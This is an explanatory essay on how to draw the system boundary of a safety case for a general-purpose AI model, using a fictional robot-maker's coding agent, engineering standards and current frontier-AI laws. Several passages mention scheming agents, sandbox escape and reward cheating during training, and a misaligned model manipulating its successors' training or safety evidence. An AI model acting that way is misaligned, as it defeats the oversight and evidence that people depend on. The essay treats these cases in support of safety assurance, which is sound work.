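# Defining the system boundary of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model

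## What a safety case is and what it could be about

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument for considering a system safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license something. AI developers have begun to write them for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. With such a model, it is far from obvious what "the system" is. It might be a file of numbers on the developer's computers, the chat service that runs on that file, a program that calls the service to write and run code, or a whole engineering department that relies on the program. People call all of these "the AI", and a safety claim can be true of one and false of another. So whoever writes a safety case has to draw a system boundary, which is the line between the system of interest,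 whose safety is at issue, and its environment, which is everything outside the line that affects the system or is affected by it.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

The definition of a safety case includes the system's stated use and setting. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes a Ministry of Defence standard under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. The objectives concern outcomes, so a developer who shows that the tests followed the best available methods must still argue that the system is safe enough.

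In a safety case, a claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. The top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. In Buhl and colleagues' example, it is in effect that the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. Nobody can test that directly, so the writer of the case breaks it into narrower and narrower claims until evidence such as a test result or an incident record can bear on each one. The arguments are the reasoning that connects each level of claims to the next.

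*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a made-up fragment to show how the parts of a safety case fit together. The fragment claims that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline. Three sub-claims support this, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol. Even if all three are true, the seven-day limit follows only if staff also carry out the steps one after another without delay. Writing that condition down lets a reviewer challenge it. The evidence for the shutdown protocol is a successful test, but the fragment also records a doubt, because there are signs that people will not follow the protocol under pressure.

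A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt a step or piece of evidence that supports it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as its poor quality. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. A badly drawn system boundary tends to produce undercutting defeaters, because the test results are correct for the system that was tested, but a different system is in use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous style of safety case, makes a systematic, documented search for defeaters an essential part of the work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) explains that writing defeaters down shows how the case could fail and where it needs a remedy.

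Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a diagram of goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning) and solutions (references to evidence), with context attached. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the firm Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, builds the same kind of tree from the three elements in its name. The choice between them matters little here, but one rule in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) is important: "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context." Context attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath it, and nothing in that argument may contradict it. If an author writes "the coding agent as installed" beside the top goal but cites a test of the bare model as evidence, the author must explain why that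 test supports a claim about the installed agent.

### From weights to deployment

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of each connection, and the resulting numerical parameters, without anything built around them, are the weights. The weights contain whatever the developer trains into the model, including some safeguards (measures that prevent, block or detect harmful use or behaviour), such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests. The developer controls the weights as long as it keeps them private, but some developers publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

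The developer of a private model keeps the weights and gives customers access to a served model, which combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany each request), filters, monitoring and access rules. A filter can block a harmful request before it reaches the weights or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. The developer usually controls all of this and can change it quickly. If the weights are published, whoever runs the model decides which of these protections to keep.

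The next layer is the scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions, memory, tools and a working loop. In the loop, the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A tool is a function or service that a model can call, such as a command line, a browser or a payment interface. Tools let a model edit a file or send money itself, rather than only return output for someone else to act on. People generally call a model with tools an agent. Different parties may control parts of this layer. The model's developer or another vendor may supply a ready-made agent, or the customer may write the scaffold in-house, and the customer often decides which files and systems the tools may reach.

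A configuration is an exact combination of weights, scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards. A deployment is a configuration in use, together with its users, operators and surroundings, including the people who give the agent work and check the results, the machinery that acts on its output, and anyone who could get hurt. The organisation deploying the agent controls most of this, but never all of it, because the supplier can update the model and users improvise.

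Much of the literature uses only two terms, "model" and "system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model (GPT-5) from the system (ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar pair in its glossary. This distinction is too coarse for a safety case, because "system" then covers both the supplier's filter and the customer's agent software, which may belong to different companies with different information to keep confidential. The layers also get mixed in practice. In Buhl and colleagues' example scope, the figure of one trillion parameters describes the weights, while the rule that anyone with a free online account may have access describes the served model. The same scope allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding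 and prompting, much of it presumably in software that nobody has written yet.

### RobotCorp

A running example helps keep the layers apart. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write product code faster and more cheaply. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5, which the scenario treats as the newest Gemini model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that humans write, so its safety team considers only the risks the agent adds, which are new kinds of mistake and scheming. Scheming means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues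 an objective at odds with RobotCorp's intentions.

The team's top-level claim is that the agent, with any updates over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that period. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The agent works for three months, but the harm counts over the whole life of the products that contain its code.

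### One claim about four objects

RobotCorp's managers might make the plainer claim in a meeting that the AI will not put a dangerous defect into robot code. The table lists four possible meanings of "the AI" in that claim.

| "The AI" is | What the claim then means | Evidence that would bear on it | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | In no software and under no prompt do these weights produce dangerously defective robot code | Tests with many prompts, scaffolds and rounds of further training | Google DeepMind |
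| The served model | Google's service, with its filters and rules, does not return such code to a customer | Tests through the customer interface, plus records of what the filters block | Google DeepMind; RobotCorp in part, from outside |
| The model with scaffold and tools | The agent, with RobotCorp's permissions, does not submit such code to the product | Trial runs on RobotCorp's own code with the same tools | RobotCorp |
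| The whole deployment | No such code gets past RobotCorp's checks and endangers someone near a robot | Planted defects to test the reviewers, trials of the robots' physical limits, incident records | RobotCorp and its customers |

The word "put" means something different when the claim is about the weights, because weights only produce text, and a person or a program has to move that text into the product. The meaning of "dangerous" also depends on the robot. A line of code that lets an arm swing too fast is dangerous on a robot that obeys it and harmless on one whose motor cannot reach that speed, so the word has no settled meaning at the level of the weights until someone specifies the robot. For the served model, a filter that looks for requests about weapons or malware would probably miss a wrong speed limit. If so, this second layer adds a great deal of protection against misuse but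 almost none against this particular harm.

Evidence gathered for one row transfers poorly to the others. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that predicting an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions relies on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, since the agent differs from the model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper acknowledges that the matter is still open. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) likewise holds that safety properties may not transfer from one deployment configuration to another.

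The truth of the claim can change as well, and in either direction. The weights may do well in every test and the agent still cause trouble, because a tool lets it alter a file that no test included. The opposite case is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that the agent writes 6,000 changes in three months and that 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous defect. That makes six defects, and the claim is plainly false of the weights, the served model and the agent. Now suppose that reviewers catch 99 defects in 100, and that physical limits on the robots stop nine in ten of the rest from hurting anyone. The expected number of harmful defects falls to

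6 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.006.

The claim is therefore very probably true of the deployment. Yet if each remaining defect would cause unacceptable harm, the risk is still about sixty times RobotCorp's allowance of 1 in 10,000. Because a claim can be very probably true of a deployment that isn't safe enough, the top-level claim needs a number or something that serves the same purpose.

The multiplication also assumes that the checks fail independently. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's own explanation of a change first may overlook whatever the explanation leaves out. Barrett and colleagues recognize this problem, so their safety case withholds the agent's explanation during the first review. Their argument for code oversight holds only if the separate protections share no way of failing. A claim about the whole deployment can hold even when the same claim about the model alone fails,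 but the safety case must then show that the protections it relies on do not fail together.

### Too narrow and too wide

A safety case's boundary can be too narrow or too broad. It is too narrow if the harm arises outside it. If RobotCorp's safety case covered only Gemini as Google supplies it, every claim might be well supported, but none would be about robots. The invented company's team nearly made a similar mistake when it considered borrowing Google DeepMind's existing case. That case concerned scheming inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight of its AI, which customers don't get with the model. The harm threshold was also different. Reviewers took Google DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Google's boundary may have suited its own purposes, but RobotCorp would have been wrong to treat a claim about one deployment as a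 claim about the model. To detect this kind of mistake, Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask, "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

The other error is to draw the boundary so wide that nobody can gather the evidence. RobotCorp could declare that its system includes Gemini's training and every customer's factory for the life of every robot, but it cannot inspect the training, and the robots' working lives have not happened yet. Even where evidence exists, a wider boundary makes the case harder to support because each thing inside it adds claims that need evidence. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With thirty components at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole drops to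 about 81%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, so confidence may be higher if a claim has two separate lines of support. It is a reason to be wary of adding claims, but it does not justify leaving out a real hazard.

RobotCorp's team first tried to make a safety case for general use of Gemini across the company, but could not. It then restricted the agent to product development and widened the system boundary to include the software development process, how the organisation learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings, which made room for more controls. The team also narrowed the decision the case was meant to inform, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. The case then became feasible in theory, but every item of evidence for the code-oversight controls in the published version is still marked "To be gathered".

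## How engineers decide what is inside a system

RobotCorp's team moved its boundary several times before its safety case became feasible. Engineers who build railways, aircraft and chemical plants have faced the same problem for decades. Their standards give terms for the system and its surroundings, but mostly don't specify where to draw the boundary between them. Work on hazards is more useful because it gives reasons for preferring one boundary to another.

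### The system of interest and its surroundings

Many of the basic terms come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an international standard on the life of a system from conception to retirement. *System-of-Interest (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives the 2015 edition's definition of the system of interest: "The system whose life cycle is under consideration." This means whichever system the engineers have decided to work on, so the definition does not help them make that decision.

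The terms for what lies outside a system are more informative. The current edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) defines the environment as the context that determines all the influences on a system. An enabling system supports the system of interest at some stage of its life but need not contribute directly to its function in operation. An interoperating system exchanges information with the system of interest and uses what it receives. If RobotCorp's system of interest is the coding agent, Google's training computers are an enabling system and RobotCorp's code repository is probably an interoperating system. The training computers finish their work on the weights before the agent writes any code, but a flaw in that work can still end up in a robot. An enabling system can also be a system of interest itself, as the training computers presumably are for Google.

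According to a note in the same standard, an operator can be part of a system or work on it from outside, depending on whether the operating instructions lie within the boundary. Similarly, RobotCorp's code reviewers are part of the system if the safety case describes and relies on their review procedure, but part of the environment if the case covers only the software.

SEBoK's *System Boundary (glossary)* (2025) follows the systems theorist Peter Checkland in defining a boundary as a distinction that an observer makes. Nothing in the physical world settles what is inside a system. The Open University's *System boundaries* gives the example of a hospital that connects its patient-monitoring systems to its medical records database, which creates a larger system with a different scope. A wrong entry in the database, which was at most an outside influence on the monitors before the change,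 is now a fault inside the larger system.

Observers can still have good reasons for where they draw a system's boundary. In *Engineered System Context*, Adcock, Wells and colleagues distinguish a narrower system of interest from a wider one. The narrower system covers what someone has authority over or controls. The wider one contains everything people need to understand how the system behaves, including parts they have no authority over. For RobotCorp, the agent's permissions and the review procedure belong to the narrower system. Gemini's weights belong only to the wider one, because RobotCorp has to understand how Gemini behaves but cannot alter it. Without this distinction, a team can easily assume that it controls everything it has studied.

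### Functions in cars and applications on railways

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the system under analysis by its function. This "item" is one or more systems that perform all or part of a vehicle-level function, such as braking. Before analysing hazards, engineers write an item definition, which describes the item's function and boundary and how it interacts with the driver, the environment and other items in the vehicle. The standard also lets a supplier develop a component without knowing which car will use it, based on written assumptions that the carmaker must later check.

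CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the newest edition of the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, divides the work differently, into generic products, generic applications and specific applications. For an interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements in a station, the computer is the generic product. The computer with software for a whole class of stations is a generic application, and the interlocking set up for one station's tracks and signals is a specific application.

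*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) explains that engineers configure each computer-based interlocking with data specific to its station, and that the safety of the trains depends on those data. People prepare the data by hand and make mistakes, and nobody can test every combination of train movements. Wrong data for one station could therefore let two trains collide even if the interlocking computer is sound. For this reason, engineers verify an interlocking in two stages. *Automatic instantiation of abstract tests on specific configurations* (2013) describes how they first verify the generic software and then adapt its tests to the configuration of each installation.

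In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the outage to show that severe harm does not require great stealth. The outage also shows that new configuration data can do serious damage even when the program that reads it has not changed.

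The railway distinction also determines which safety approvals can be reused. Under cross-acceptance, a product that one authority has accepted is acceptable to other authorities without further assessment. CENELEC intends this for generic products and generic applications, not specific applications. Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, requires at least an application-specific safety case for the later stages of a project's approval, although that case may refer to generic ones. Under an earlier CRR template, only an application-specific safety case can support permission to put the project into service.

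In these terms, Gemini as Google serves it resembles a generic product, a ready-made coding agent resembles a generic application, and the agent installed at RobotCorp is a specific application. This helps explain why RobotCorp could not reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, which was close to a specific-application case for Google itself. Railway authorities do not pass specific-application cases to one another. A generic case for Gemini would have been more useful, but only as one input to RobotCorp's own case.

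### Leveson's account of hazards

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson accepts that whoever defines a system can draw its boundary anywhere. She argues that they should therefore choose the most useful boundary, which for safety means one that includes the accident-related conditions that the designer has some control over.

The argument depends on her definition of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, start with losses, which are whatever the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, damage to property or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if it coincides with some particular worst-case environment. In short:

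hazard + environmental conditions → loss

The hazard belongs to the system, and the conditions that turn it into a loss belong to the environment. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the number of deaths depends on the wind, where people live and how well the local government has prepared for emergencies. The plant's designers control none of these, but they can design against an uncontrolled release, so the release is a better choice of hazard than "residents die". Assuming worst-case conditions also prevents them from relying on luck. An uncontrolled release is a hazard even when the plant stands in empty countryside, because people may later move nearby for jobs or cheap land.

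Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state to be prevented. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, because flying is what aircraft are for, even though an aircraft in flight could crash. A hazard must also describe the system as a whole, because a failed part is only a possible cause, and a loss can occur without one. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company near the coast of Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the device, and tow trucks had to drag them off at the port, even though every part of every car had worked as intended.

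The same component can also create different hazards in different places. Any automatic door can close on somebody, but one in a building may also trap people during a fire, and one on a train may open between stations. The train's designers must reconcile two requirements: the door must stay shut when the train is not at a platform, but it must open in an emergency. Leveson concludes that engineers can trace a system's hazards down to its components, but cannot find those hazards by examining components one at a time.

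If the boundary is based on control, a designer could draw it tightly and dismiss everything else as environment. To prevent this, Leveson argues that someone should first analyse the larger system, including its organisations and people, and then pass safety requirements down to the designers of the parts. This may also be cheaper, because a change to the launch site or procedures might remove a danger that would otherwise force awkward compromises in a spacecraft's design. However, this approach assumes that somebody has authority over the larger system. A local government can keep houses away from a chemical plant, but it is much less clear who has comparable authority when a company buys access to a model from one firm and sells robots to many others.

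### Three tests for a boundary

Leveson's account suggests two tests for a proposed boundary, and the nature of a safety case adds a third.

A proposed system boundary passes the state test if people can write the hazard as a state that the system never needs to be in. Leveson and Thomas provide a template for the sentence describing the hazard, which names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to. They warn against using the word "unsafe" in the condition, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. If the sentence makes no sense without facts from outside the boundary, the boundary is probably too narrow.

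The control test is whether someone responsible for the system can prevent that state, or at least make it rarer or less harmful. Almost everything is under someone's control, so the writer of the case should name the responsible person or organisation.

The evidence test is whether the party making the case can gather evidence about the hazard, such as how often the system enters the hazardous state. Leveson's rule for boundaries does not include this test, but a safety case needs it because people may be able to describe and influence a state without being able to find out whether their efforts work. The party only has to be able to obtain the evidence, so a case may pass at the planning stage, before anyone has run a trial.

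The state test tends to widen the boundary until it includes whatever makes the hazard dangerous. The other two tests tend to shrink it towards what the party can influence and observe. Sometimes no boundary passes all three, and the party then has to narrow the intended use or obtain a commitment from whoever controls the missing part. Several boundaries may also pass, and the tests don't determine which of those is best.

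### The tests at RobotCorp

RobotCorp's top-level claim already contains the losses. Call a death, or more than one casualty, L-1, and a financial loss above $10 million L-2. The example here is an arm that moves too fast in a workspace it shares with people. A first attempt at a hazard for the weights might be:

> Gemini's weights produce code that makes a robot arm exceed its speed limit for shared workspaces [L-1, L-2].

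This has the right form but fails the state test, because neither the arm nor its limit is part of the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one robot's limit is 0.25 metres per second and another's is 1 metre per second, so that a speed of 0.8 is dangerous only on the first. The team could try to keep the robots out of the sentence:

> Gemini's weights can produce code that sets an arm's speed to 0.8 metres per second.

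The hazard is now a state of the weights, but the weights need to be in that state for Gemini to program the second robot, so it fails for the same reason as "aircraft in flight".

The control test also works badly here. Google DeepMind can retrain the weights but has no reason to know the speed limit of each RobotCorp product, while RobotCorp knows the limits but cannot retrain the weights. For the evidence test, Google DeepMind could run as many prompts as it liked and record the speeds in the resulting code, but it could not identify which speeds were dangerous without the robots' specifications. RobotCorp could identify them, but it can only test Gemini through Google's service, so its results would describe the model as Google serves it.

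The weights are a more plausible boundary for other hazards, such as their ability to give a novice working instructions for a chemical weapon. This hazard can be described without mentioning a robot or factory, and a coding agent does not need that ability. Google DeepMind could try to train it away and measure what remained. The failure above therefore comes from combining these weights with the earlier hazard, and anyone writing a safety case for a different hazard would have to apply the tests again.

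For the whole deployment, the hazard might be:

> The deployment (agent, code reviewers, release process and robots) has a robot in service moving faster than its limit for shared workspaces [L-1, L-2].

This passes the state test. The robot and its limit are inside the boundary, no robot needs to exceed that limit to do its job, and the worst-case environment is a person within reach of the arm. The sentence leaves out defective code on purpose, because defective code is a cause. That is slightly awkward for RobotCorp, whose safety case covers only the risk that the agent adds, but in the argument under the hazard the team can count only the cases of excessive speed to which the agent's code contributed. If the team wrote "because of the agent's code" into the hazard, it could miss cases with mixed causes, such as a human engineer's mistaken repair of something the agent wrote.

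RobotCorp has considerable control over this state. It sets the agent's permissions and the review procedure, and it could fit a motor that cannot exceed the limit regardless of the code. It does not decide who approaches a robot in a customer's factory. A fence that RobotCorp installs can therefore go inside the boundary, while the customer's staff and their habits stay outside unless RobotCorp can influence them. "The whole deployment" passes the control test only if it excludes what RobotCorp cannot influence. Leveson and Thomas's diagrams of who controls whom can help with harder cases inside an organisation.

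Engineers can also get the evidence from planted defects, bench trials and speeds recorded in service, except for the robots' later years.

### Where the comparison with physical products strains

An item definition under ISO 26262 starts with a function, but Gemini has no fixed function, since the same weights can write robot code, a tax letter or a poem. EN 50129 covers general-purpose equipment within a signalling system, such as power supplies and display screens. A power supply is general-purpose in a different sense from a model, because it does one thing that many systems need. Leveson's method suits a model better than a function-based method does, because it starts from losses and does not assume that the specified functions are safe. However, she and Thomas define a system as components that act together towards a common goal, and the goal of a set of weights is hard to identify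 until somebody deploys it.

Users can also rebuild what surrounds the model. An engineer who sets up an interlocking for a new station changes its data but not the generic software, whereas a model's customer can write a new scaffold, connect a payment tool or, if the weights are public, train them further. Adcock and colleagues describe an older arrangement for products, in which the supplier states the intended use and the customer formally agrees to keep to it. Google could make such an agreement with RobotCorp, but a publisher of weights is unlikely to be able to enforce one against everyone who downloads them. Systems engineers use the term "late binding" for systems that join a service only at or near the moment of delivery. An agent that picks up a new tool halfway through a task fits that description, so the written boundary is out of date before the task is finished.

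This freedom makes the worst-case environment much harder to specify. Engineers at a chemical plant know roughly how bad the weather can get. For published weights, the worst case includes scaffolds that nobody has built yet and people who are trying to cause harm. ISO/IEC/IEEE's definition of safety partly helps, because it concerns what a system does "under defined conditions". The writer of a safety case can define those conditions, but must then show that real use stays within them. RobotCorp has some chance of showing this for an agent that runs on its own computers.

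Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to dividing AI safety cases into separate components, such as a case for pretraining alone, because the stages of a model's development are interrelated. A similar worry applies to the railway scheme's division between generic and specific cases. A generic case is useful only if the product's relevant properties carry over from one application to the next. Engineers can specify the generic software of an interlocking and check it against that specification at each station, but nobody has a comparable specification for everything Gemini may do inside a new scaffold. A supplier's generic case for a model would therefore have to list the scaffolds and tools for which its findings hold, and a customer who connected a different tool would have to test the agent again before relying on it.

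## Start from the decision the case supports and the object the law names

RobotCorp's team made its safety case feasible partly by changing the decision it supported. Most teams would do well to settle the decision first. A decision has a decision-maker, a date, and consequences if the answer is yes, and the safety case has to cover those consequences. Buhl and colleagues write about decisions to develop a system, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning it and applying safeguards to it, or to deploy it, which means releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. These two categories include at least four decisions that need different boundaries, and some developers make a fifth, about everything they are running at once.

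| Decision | Object of the safety case | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | The run, including its changing weights, tasks, sandbox and monitoring | The developer |
| Use the model inside the company | The model with internal tools, permissions and staff | The developer |
| Release the model through an API | The served model and its access rules | The developer, with facts about use from customers |
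| Adopt the model in a product | The deployment, including the product | The customer, with facts about the model from the developer |
| Carry on with all current development and deployment | The company's models and its safeguards on a given date | The developer's senior management |

### From the training run to the product

A training run is an awkward subject for a safety case because the weights change during it, but it can still do harm. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve running code, so a model that breaks out of its test environment could attack other computers long before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning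 run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes three things OpenAI wants the documentation to cover. The first is the training itself, in which people and programs check the data, adjust the graders and repair faulty tasks that would let the model earn a high score by cheating. The second is containment, meaning the security of the sandbox (the closed environment where the model acts) and of the research computers that host it. The third is live monitoring, under which the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

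OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run at once when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. The object has to be the run because a hole in the sandbox can invalidate the argument for continuing without changing the weights. Customers and the filters on the public service can stay outside this boundary.

Only the developer can make the safety case for a training run. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case. A different person looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Each of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. The guidelines also call for giving auditors enough access to check the case, which is important because the leader, the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

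The weights stop changing when the training run ends, but the argument about the sandbox does not carry over to the model's first real use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for each stage. During research, the company relies on sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended) and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

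For internal use, the boundary has to include the staff, the internal tools and whatever the model can access, such as the company's own code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, notes that internal tools may be less restricted than the company's products. If so, testing the public service's filters provides no evidence about an engineer who works without them. The developer can gather the evidence easily because it holds nearly all the relevant facts, but this also makes the evidence hard for anyone else to check.

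When a developer releases a model through an API (application programming interface), customers' software sends requests to the model. The developer controls the served model and can see the requests, but usually can't see what the software does with the answers. The safety case can include the developer's filters, account checks and enforcement of its rules, and must state its assumptions about customers' software. It should also cover the security of the weights, because a thief would get them without the filters. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue against harm both through their products and through theft of the weights.

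Adopting a model in a product is the decision that the literature on frontier safety cases covers least. Buhl and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that build products on frontier models from their term "developer". RobotCorp is such a company. The boundary of its safety case is the whole deployment, and it can vouch for most of that until a robot reaches a customer's factory. For Gemini, it relies on what Google discloses and on its own external tests. As a rough rule, each company should be responsible for what it can change and tell the others what they need to know about it.

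### A company's whole set of models

Anthropic's policy covers much more than one model. Under version 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of its "models and actions" as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

The scope rules cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover an internal model if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are those from automated research and from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models.

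For each model in scope, Anthropic describes the security, deployment safeguards and alignment measures in place. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses much of the risk anyway, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

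A good reason to draw the boundary around a company is that a separate safety case for each model could miss harm that starts with one model and occurs through another. For example, Anthropic worries that a misaligned model in heavy internal use could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety. Models also share monitoring and security staff, and separate safety cases could each count all of that staff's time.

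The drawback is that a Risk Report goes out of date. If Anthropic publishes one report 30 days after its coverage date and the next six months later, a change made the day after the first coverage date could be missing from Risk Reports for about seven months. The policy partly makes up for this with separate analyses of individual models. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Adding a powerful new tool to a model that is already public would probably not trigger a separate analysis, although it might change the risk more than new weights would.

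Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning here and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a legal document of that kind, and it applies to frontier models as California defines them and to "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under EU law. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Each company may therefore describe the same weights in several documents with different boundaries, so a reviewer should check which document a claim comes from.

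### What the laws call a model

The EU AI Act (2024) defines models and systems separately. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream systems. According to a recital to the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The definition of a model applies however the provider puts the model on the market, so it covers both weights that anyone can download and weights behind an API, even though the two need different arguments in a safety case.

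As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Anything the provider does to the model after the main pretraining run normally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. EU law may therefore treat two versions with quite different safeguards as one model, but a safety case has to treat them as two configurations. As a rule of thumb, a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. RobotCorp only sends requests to Gemini, so it is far below that threshold.

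Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign to help show that they comply, covers only these models. Its signatories accept that they cannot assess a model in isolation. They must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the surrounding system, the other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available when it runs. Their tests should match the scaffolds and tools of the expected use, and their list of risk sources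 includes access to tools and the level of human oversight. So although the legal object is still the model, much of the evidence has to be about the systems that use it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the word "model" differently. The act, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the EU definition of an AI *system*. Anyone who copies a claim about "the model" from an EU document into a Californian one should check whether it still has the same subject.

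The text of SB 53 does not settle whether the act covers whole agents, but the more natural reading is that it covers the weights and whatever the developer supplies with them, and not a customer's scaffold. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. To "deploy" the model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software". Software that a third party combines with the model is presumably not part of the model.

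SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, but the act still covers it. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in a public framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that covers intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The framework also describes how the developer decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer has some freedom over whether adding a built-in tool counts as one.

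New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state (New York State Senate, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, but its framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the law also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and is the first in the US to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Like the other two acts, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures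 Act* defines catastrophic risk by the harm that a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model contributes to.

### When the duty follows the model and the harm depends on the system

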